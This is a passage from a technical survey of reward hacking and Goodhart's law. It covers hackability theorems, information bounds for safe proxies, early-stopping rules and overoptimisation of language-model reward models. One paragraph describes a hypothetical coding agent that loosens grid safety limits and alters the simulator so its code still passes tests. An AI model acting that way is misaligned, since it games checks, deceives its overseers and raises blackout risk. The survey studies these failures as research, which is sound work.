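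The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of visit frequencies, which means that policies with the same return lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two objectives cross at some policy, they divide its surroundings into four wedges. Both objectives rise in one wedge, both fall in the opposite wedge, and in the other two, one objective rises while the other falls. An agent that can move in any direction can move into either of those two. Such conflict is impossible only if the surfaces coincide and both objectives rise on the same side. Because the surfaces are flat, agreement around one policy extends to every other policy.

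There is also a recipe for finding a harmful direction. Ignore any part of the rewards that no change of policy can affect, and scale what remains so that the two reward vectors, $u$ and $v$, each have length one. Now move the visit frequencies in the direction $u - v$. The objectives change by

$$u\cdot(u-v) = 1 - u\cdot v \quad \text{and} \quad v\cdot(u-v) = -(1 - u\cdot v).$$

The product $u \cdot v$ is below 1 unless the two vectors are identical, so one objective gains exactly what the other loses.

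Skalse and colleagues give a proof without geometry for agents that can toss a coin once at the start and stick to the result. If a pair of objectives is not hackable, some policy is best for both and some policy is worst for both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives a scale on which to place every other policy. Suppose a policy is as good as a 40% chance of the best policy (and otherwise the worst) on the first objective, but as good as a 60% chance on the second. A 50% chance is then better than that policy on the first objective and worse on the second, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore sit at the same point on both scales, which makes the rankings identical.

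The conflict persists even among policies that already do well on the proxy, which are the ones a good learning algorithm would keep, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's maximum still contains an open set. For example, suppose every robot under consideration cleans the attic at least 99% of the time. A robot that goes from 99% to 100% in the attic, but from always cleaning the kitchen to never cleaning it, gains 0.01 on the attic-only objective and loses 0.99 on the other. Considering only nearly deterministic policies does not remove the conflict either, for the same reason.

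*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the argument to agents that have the right objective but a wrong model of how the world responds to their actions. It defines two models as exploitable if some change of policy is better according to one and worse according to the other. On large sets of policies, this is also essentially unavoidable unless the two models rank all policies the same way or one of them makes every policy equally good. Two agents with the same objective can therefore disagree about what to do just because they expect different consequences. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to keep such disagreements within a chosen tolerance.

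### Finite sets of policies

The wedge argument needs small changes of policy, which a finite set of policies doesn't allow. For example, a robot that must either clean the kitchen or skip it cannot clean it slightly less often. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every reward function on a finite set of policies, there is another that ranks the policies differently, doesn't rate them all equally, and doesn't form a hackable pair with the first.

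To find the partner, they gradually turn the reward function towards its opposite. With finitely many policies, there is a smallest gap between policies that differ in value, so a slight turn reverses no rankings. Eventually, two policies that used to differ in value become equal, but no ranking has reversed yet. In the attic-and-kitchen example, a designer can lower the kitchen's weight from 1 to 0 without reversing the ranking of any two of the four cleaning plans. Only a negative weight, which would penalise the robot for cleaning the kitchen, creates a conflict.

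The original theorem required only two policies with different visit frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit frequencies must also not all lie on a single line. Along a line, an objective can only increase in one direction, increase in the other or stay constant, so any two objectives that distinguish between the policies must either agree completely or oppose each other completely. This is always the case with just two policies, because their visit frequencies always lie on a line. The correction is minor, but it shows that having fewer options doesn't always reduce conflict.

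Even where the theorem holds, the options for a simpler proxy may be limited. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, and therefore four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, a proxy could give two policies equal value, but giving three policies equal value always gave the fourth the same value.

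The escape also has limited practical use. The construction starts from the true reward, which a designer who resorts to a proxy cannot write down. Many learning algorithms adjust action probabilities continuously, which brings back the small changes that the wedge argument needs.

### What hackability does not establish

The theorem guarantees that some improvement in one objective harms the other, but not that an optimiser will choose that improvement. If a robot pursues the attic-only objective by cleaning the attic more often and changes nothing else, it also raises the objective that counts both rooms. It has no reason to neglect the kitchen unless doing so helps with the attic.

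Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a disagreement even when the policy has a low proxy return and a high true return, although an agent optimising the proxy would hardly ever find such a policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A simple policy with such returns is more worrying, because it may appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore disagreements below a certain size, or weight each one by the probability that the optimiser encounters it.

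Hackability also compares two policies with each other, not with a default outcome, so both may be better than doing nothing. In the cleaning example, if the default is a robot that cleans no rooms, no policy can lower either objective below its default value, yet some of the pairs of objectives are hackable. Because hackability is almost universal, learning that A's and B's objectives are hackable is little evidence that A will harm B.

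The result means that a designer cannot rely on the form of a reward for a narrow task to make it safe, however an agent pursues it. Such a reward is almost certain to be hackable when measured against people's broader values. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy itself before deployment.

### Doing nothing useful and optimising the wrong thing

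The information argument does involve a default and a definite optimiser. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a designer has preferences over outcomes, scored from −1 to 1, and gives the agent a fixed proxy. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them. The model doesn't cover systems that learn to imitate human actions.

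The paper compares the agent's performance with two baselines. One is the best that an uninformed policy can achieve, meaning a policy that contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The paper calls this baseline the contemporary value because it represents the designer's situation before any AI system has changed it.

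The other baseline, the primordial value, is the best expected result for the designer when an agent that knows its environment perfectly pursues an uninformed reward function. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximise the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would do all it could to produce whatever scenes happened to score highly, and these might look nothing like the present world. The paper assumes that the primordial value is near zero, far below the contemporary value, and calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two.

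Only a capable agent can do this much harm. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. An agent that made random edits would struggle to get any change accepted. A capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit. It could then loosen the limits to reduce outages, and alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. Both steps increase its reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer could forbid either trick after discovering it, but the paper argues that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

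The uninformed policy is a slightly awkward default, because random actions can cause harm if the agent already controls something dangerous. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace it with the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, which matches the ordinary idea of a default outcome. They also replace the primordial value with an "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events that is unconnected to human preferences and very simple to describe. For example, every state of the world could be equally likely at every moment.

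They measure how catastrophic a result is by where it falls between these two points. If the world is worth 0.6 without the agent and 0.1 on the orthogonal course, an agent that leaves it worth 0.35 has caused half of that loss. The loss from a robot knocking over a vase is a negligible part of the gap. Marklund and colleagues reject the best attainable value as a reference point because an agent can fall short of it and still be useful. They also reject the worst attainable value because it represents a malicious agent, one with an antagonistic objective, and they want to describe the damage done by an agent that is merely indifferent. People who cut down a rainforest are a catastrophe for the animals in it, but the animals would fare worse if people set out to torture them.

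### The number of bits a safe proxy needs

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a minimum for $I$, the number of bits of information that a proxy must contain about the true objective if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

$$I \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the safety threshold, and $b$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Attainability, $\alpha$, is the probability that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

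The paper explains the bound with a simplified case in which each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Telling the agent to produce one specific safe outcome probably wouldn't work, because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy therefore has to give a long list of safe outcomes for the agent to try in turn. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent would have to try about a million on average. The total information needed is then roughly the length of the list multiplied by the information in each entry.

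Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The bracket is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33,$$

and dividing by one millionth gives about 2.3 million bits. In the simplified case, a baseline term of 0.01 means that one outcome in a hundred is safe. Picking out a safe one with certainty would take about 6.6 bits, but an average performance of 0.5 requires less.

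A file of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs, but collecting that much information about preferences is harder. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer who learned only from such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, a large but not astronomical number. The minimum depends mainly on attainability, and rises to 2.3 trillion bits if attainability is one in a trillion. The baseline term matters much less. With attainability back at one in a million, reducing the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the minimum only to about 9 million bits.

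The paper's estimate for a coding agent is far higher. An outcome there is a future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one record in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to find one, however long each record was. The plan would need terabytes per outcome only if safe records were almost unimaginably rare. They might be, since nearly every arbitrary string of data is gibberish. But a designer could exclude most of the gibberish with a short rule, and the theorem doesn't account for such rules.

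### Whether one judgement can cover many outcomes

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other, however similar. If it learned that a blackout on Monday was bad, it would still not know whether a blackout on Tuesday was bad. People's preferences aren't independent in this way, and a single instruction to keep the safety limits in place would cover a vast number of outcomes.

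The paper partly answers this by dividing the outcomes into groups, giving every outcome in a group the same reward and keeping the rewards of different groups independent. The agent knows the groups, so one judgement settles the value of a whole group. The same bound holds, but $\alpha$ becomes the probability that the agent can reach the group at all. The paper then considers environments without chance and assumes that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so generalising doesn't reduce the bound.

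The result depends heavily on this last assumption. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that the agent can reach at least one of them is about 63%. With the same threshold and baseline term as before, the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real-world attainability presumably lies between these extremes, since similar outcomes tend, but not always, to be possible or impossible together. Many of the broad categories people care about, such as a grid that keeps working, are also attainable in most circumstances. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. The theorem is sound, but until that work is done, the claim that a safe proxy requires a prohibitive amount of information is a conjecture about real preferences.

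The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues give reasons to expect people's preferences to be related to the state of the world. People have altered the world to suit themselves and continue to do so. Their preferences also evolved in it, which is why they want oxygen and live where it is available. An agent could therefore learn something about human preferences by observing its environment, without any message from the designer. The model excludes this because the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

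Lifting that restriction may considerably reduce the burden on the designer, who can then correct the mistakes an agent makes instead of anticipating every mistake it could make. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed proxy and train an agent on it. They then collect preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, use them to learn a correction to the proxy, and repeat. The correction concentrates on behaviour that the proxy had wrongly scored highly. On benchmark tasks known to produce reward hacking, this method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer preferences to perform well.

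These results suggest that a proxy can have very bad effects and still need only a few corrections. They don't refute the bound, because the tasks are far simpler than running an electricity grid and the preferences came from a statistical model of human choice. The method also requires the agent to misbehave before anyone corrects it, which is acceptable in a simulation but could be disastrous outside one.

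Finally, the agent in the model explicitly maximises its proxy during deployment. But developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning and then freeze them, so the deployed systems don't explicitly optimise anything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves open when such systems are safe, and notes that they may still behave as if they were pursuing an objective.

### Gains from limited capability

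The same paper proves that a proxy with very little information can still be useful to an agent that doesn't optimise it too hard. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, subject to a penalty that grows as its choices move away from that starting point. The optimisation pressure, $\lambda$, sets how much the proxy counts relative to the penalty. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent stays where it started, and as $\lambda$ rises, it comes to act like the unrestricted maximiser.

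The paper calls the result Goldilocks' Law. If the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out to differ in quality, there is something to gain by choosing among them, and some positive amount of pressure with a suitable proxy improves on the contemporary value.

For the proof, the paper builds a proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise. Shrinking the reward enough reduces the proxy's information about it to any desired amount. The noise is unrelated to the true reward, so at very low pressure its effects cancel out on average, while the small contribution from the true reward still favours the better policies. The initial rate of improvement equals the shrinking factor multiplied by the average variance in the policies' true values. Suppose two starting policies look equally good in advance, but one turns out to be worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, which gives a variance of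 0.01. If the proxy contains the true reward at a tenth of its size, expected performance begins to rise from 0.5 at a rate of 0.001 per unit of pressure.

The guaranteed gain can therefore be very small. If the proxy has too little information to meet the bound, optimising it much harder eventually takes performance below the safety threshold, a Goodhart effect that ends in harm. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its version from before reinforcement learning or by stopping training early. The theorem offers some support for these methods, but it assumes that the proxy's errors are random. Real proxies often have systematic errors, as when exam marks reward cheating, and then even gentle optimisation may make performance worse.

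## The view that harm depends on the difference between objectives and the pressure applied

If two objectives are a hackable pair, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, but an agent may never have a reason to make that change. Karwowski and colleagues explain when it would have one. Roughly, if the two objectives are similar enough, pursuing one also raises the other until the agent reaches a limit on what it can do. After that, pursuing the first can lower the second.

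### The angle between two objectives

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, so one can picture it as an arrow pointing towards the visit frequencies that earn more reward. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions by the angle between their arrows, ignoring any part of the reward that no policy can affect. The two functions then rank all policies in the same order if the angle is zero and in opposite orders if it is 180 degrees.

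This view models learning as steepest ascent, in which the agent always changes its visit frequencies in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. Most learning algorithms should follow a roughly similar path, since they also increase reward in small steps.

Suppose an agent optimises a proxy and starts well inside the attainable set, where it can move in any direction. It moves along the proxy's arrow. If the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow both have length one and the angle between them is $\theta$, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and changes the true reward by $\cos\theta$. The cosine is positive for any angle below 90 degrees, so both rewards rise. At 60 degrees, the true reward gains half as much as the proxy.

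Eventually the agent reaches the edge of the attainable set, for example because it has stopped taking some action altogether. It then follows the edge in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. This changes the angle between its path and the true reward's arrow, and if the new angle is more than 90 degrees, the true reward starts to fall. Each further edge turns the path again, so the true reward may start to fall there too.

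Karwowski and colleagues also expect the true reward to become more likely to fall as optimisation pressure increases. Because the attainable set is convex, each stretch of the path yields less proxy reward per unit of movement than the one before. The path therefore turns further away from the direction of the proxy reward, which leaves more room for it to point against the true reward.

### How an edge turns the path

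In the ten-unit example, A's path runs from (2, 4) to (6, 4) and then along the boundary to (10, 0). Suppose B's objective is its own holding plus some multiple of A's, positive if B benefits from A's success and negative if B resents it.

| Value to B of each unit A holds | Angle between the objectives | B's value at (2, 4) | At (6, 4) | At (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 117° | 3 | 1 | −5 |
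| 0 | 90° | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 63° | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 45° | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 34° | 7 | 13 | 15 |

On the first stretch, B's value rises whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. On the second, B loses one of its own units for every unit A gains, so its value falls unless B values A's units at least as much as its own, which happens at 45 degrees or less. Between 45 and 90 degrees, B's value rises and then falls. At 63 degrees it returns exactly to its default, so there is a Goodhart effect but no harm. If each of A's units were worth 0.4 to B, B's value would rise from 4.8 to 6.4 and then fall to 4, which is both a Goodhart effect and harm.

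The 45-degree threshold comes from the slope of this particular boundary. In the earlier example, a robot cleans an attic and a kitchen half the time each and is then rewarded only for the attic. The two rooms don't compete for the robot's time, so the attainable set is a square. Steepest ascent increases attic cleaning to 100% and stops there, leaving the kitchen at 50%. The owner's return therefore never falls, even if the owner cares so much about the kitchen that the angle between the two objectives is close to 90 degrees. A shared budget, like the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, gives the set a slanted edge, and following that edge towards more attic cleaning reduces kitchen cleaning.

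Harm to B also depends on where the agents start. If A and B started at (6, 4), with no slack, B would lose as soon as A gained in the 63-degree case. Karwowski and colleagues can promise an early rise only because their agents start by choosing actions at random, which puts them well inside the attainable set. An agent that takes over from a well-run status quo may start much closer to an edge of that set.

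### How often the true reward fell in small simulated worlds

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in four kinds of small simulated environment: square grids with up to 14 squares a side, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, worlds of up to 512 states with random transitions, and branching trees. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random and set some of the values to zero. They used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies, from very similar to the true reward to nearly unrelated. They then optimised each proxy at increasing levels of pressure and recorded the true return.

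Of the 30,400 resulting data points, 19.3% showed a drop in true reward from its peak. Goodhart effects therefore don't require a specially constructed example, but in about four cases out of five the agent could pursue an imperfect proxy as hard as possible without any such drop. Drops were less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small, as the geometry predicts, and less severe when the agent was short-sighted.

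We can infer little about real systems from the 19.3% figure, because it depends on how the experimenters mixed their environments and proxies. If they had blended in less of the second reward function, the angles would have been smaller and drops presumably rarer. Designers of real systems also choose proxies that seem to track what they want, rather than drawing them at random, and they correct the obvious failures, which should reduce the rate. But the remaining errors may be systematic and hard to notice, such as rewarding answers that merely look right, and those could make drops more common. The figure also isn't a rate of harm, because it includes drops of any size and measures them from the peak, so the agent may still have ended up doing better than its starting policy.

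### Stopping before the true reward falls

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its angle to the proxy is at most $\theta$. The rule is to stop as soon as the next stretch of the path would satisfy

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_1 \rVert .$$

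The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of movement in the visit frequencies, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow. If that arrow has length one and makes an angle $\varphi$ with the path, the gain per unit of movement is $\cos\varphi$. The sine comes from the worst case, where the proxy's arrow lies directly between the path and the true reward's arrow. The true reward's arrow is at an angle $\theta$ to the proxy's, so it makes an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ with the path. The true reward falls if this angle is more than 90 degrees, which happens exactly when $\cos\varphi$ is less than $\sin\theta$.

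In the ten-unit example, A gains 1 per unit of movement on the first stretch and about 0.71 on the second. A must stop at (6, 4) if the designer knows only that the angle is at most 63 degrees (sine 0.89), but can safely go on to (10, 0) if the designer knows it is at most 34 degrees (sine 0.55).

When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule in their experiments, it prevented every drop in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, and the average loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule loses reward because it guards against the worst true reward within the bound, when most of the others would have kept rising. In the ten-unit example, a designer who assumes an angle of up to 63 degrees when the actual angle is 34 stops with B at 13 instead of 15.

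If the actual angle is larger than the designer's bound, an agent that follows the rule may do as badly as one that never stops. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expert judgements of the true reward, or from the amount of data used to learn the proxy. Both methods are plausible for a narrow task, but harder to apply when the true reward includes everything people care about.

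### When the proxy is the goal plus an error

A statistical version of the same view leaves out policies and edges. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy score as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error. Optimising means taking a large number of options and keeping only those with the highest scores, as an employer might do with applicants who sit a test. The smaller the fraction kept, the greater the pressure.

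The result depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, that is, how quickly extreme values become rare. The normal distribution has thin tails, so values far from the average almost never occur. A power-law distribution, which often describes wealth, has heavy tails, so a few values are far larger than the rest.

If the goal and the error are independent and both normal, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. Each increase in score is split between goal and error in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, half of it is a gain in the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak Goodhart's law, because the correlation between score and goal among the selected options slowly falls to zero even as the goal rises. The top applicants are better than everyone else, but their scores are so similar that they are little help in choosing among them.

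If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a slightly heavier tail, further selection eventually stops helping. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of the goal rises and then levels off, at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1. By then, selection has achieved most of what is possible.

With a power-law error, the expected goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average with no selection. Suppose a clerk occasionally adds a few zeros to an applicant's score by mistake. Moderate selection still finds good applicants, but the very highest scores are all mistakes, and the applicants who received them are no better than average. If the goal also has a power-law distribution, extreme scores mostly indicate a good option when the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, and a large error when it is lighter. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed,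 the harmful phase began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

The falling phase harms the goal only in comparison with milder selection. If the error is independent of the goal, a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach the required score, so the average goal value of the selected options can't fall below the average of all the options. If the default outcome is a random choice, an independent error can therefore produce a Goodhart effect but no expected harm.

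Optimising a measure harms the goal only if the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same average and variance for every option, but a heavier tail for worse options. The most extreme scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They regard this result as suggestive because the simulation is very simple.

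Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, examine two kinds of dependence between the goal and the error. In the first, which they call benign, both are normally distributed and correlated, and the goal varies more than the error, so the goal still rises without limit as selection gets stronger. In the second, the error has a power-law tail and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so strong selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is thinner. Raising the required score tenfold divides the expected goal by about 100 if the tail exponent is 3, and by about 1,000 if it is 4. The harm therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

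In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model trained to predict people's preferences, and developers optimise a language model against it. They usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward model's errors are thin-tailed, loosening this penalty lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with thin tails. This is reassuring about those models, but the thin-tailed result assumes that errors are independent of the goal, and the researchers warn that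 future sources of reward may have heavy tails.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. They argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down what people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tails of the error or predict when optimisation will start to do damage. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it leaves open how large the margin should be. Neth's method of stopping once things get worse doesn't require a prediction, but it is little use where the damage would be hard to see or impossible to reverse.

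### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. A regressional failure occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest are unlikely to be the very best. An extremal failure occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation held. In a causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, just as holding a match to a thermometer doesn't heat the room.

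The fourth kind is adversarial, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. For example, if a search engine ranks pages by the number of links to them, site owners may start buying links. This is the only kind that needs a second agent, since the other three can occur when a single agent optimises a proxy and nobody responds to it.

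Independent normal errors are the standard case of regressional failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that such errors make the goal rise more slowly than the proxy but can't make the goal fall. If the goal does fall, either the errors have some other distribution or a different kind of failure is involved. The account based on angles is closest to extremal failure, since the two rewards diverge at edges that less optimised behaviour seldom reaches.

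### Proxies that are accurate under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues build the difference between ordinary and optimised behaviour into their definition of reward hacking. They call $\tilde{R}$ a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{J}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - J}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0,$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the base policy visits, $\tilde{J}$ and $J$ are the average rewards there, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it can earn less true reward than the base policy.

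The definition puts no limit on how wrong the proxy can be about behaviour that the base policy never shows. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps to the highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so this behaviour barely affects the correlation.

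They also prove a lower bound on the true gain:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde{R})}{\tilde{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the visit frequencies of the two policies. It is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does.

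This is close to the early-stopping rule, with distance now measured by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the sine. The bound guarantees that the true reward improves if the proxy gain per unit of distance is greater than this sine. If the correlation is 0.8, the sine is 0.6. A policy at distance 1 from the base policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must then improve the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. At distance 2, the same proxy gain would make the bound negative, so it would not guarantee an improvement.

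Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a flawed proxy in five environments, with and without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
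| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

In every environment, optimising the proxy did harm without a penalty and good with the best penalty. "Best" here means the kind and strength of penalty that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess which penalty that is. In insulin dosing, penalising differences in actions alone left patients no better off than the base policy did, because slightly smaller doses at each step added up to very unhealthy glucose levels. Penalising differences in the states that patients reached prevented this.

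For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough pressure.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Using a large reward model to represent the true objective goes back to a systematic study of these effects by Gao and colleagues in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

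The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted only as early stopping, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

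Both formulas set the original model's score to zero, so they also predict where overoptimisation becomes harm. Under best-of-$n$, the score returns to zero at twice the value of $d$ at which it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The margin for best-of-$n$ is wide in practice, since if the score peaked at 1,000 samples, harm would begin only at around 50 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical barrier because it can keep moving away from the original model.

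More recent work still finds a rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes training language models to write stories, with other language models as judges. A larger judge provided the reference ratings on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. With feedback from a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict, the story-writing model's reference rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. This fall is measured from the peak, so it shows a Goodhart effect but not necessarily harm.

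The same experiments show that a more accurate proxy isn't always safer to optimise. Training had raised that judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. Yet at step 460, a writer trained with the untrained version of the judge had a higher rating (542) than the one trained with the more accurate version, although its peak had been lower. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed set, but produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suggests why. Accuracy on human stories measures agreement under ordinary behaviour, and optimisation moves the writer away from such stories. But the two types of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference judge is also imperfect. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written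 pairs, and its reliability on the optimised stories is unknown.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained this way show similar degradation when they move far enough from their starting point.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality, and the data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. If $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

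$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data give the policy no information about the rest. The policy can at best pick the best relevant answer among those, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. The limit is about 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 relevant comparisons and about 5.4 with a million. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The theorem gives an upper bound on improvement but doesn't predict how far performance falls if a developer optimises harder than the data allow.

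An imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among a model's answers. Under these methods, the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate, but it always picks the best one.

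## The view that opposed preferences matter more than scarcity

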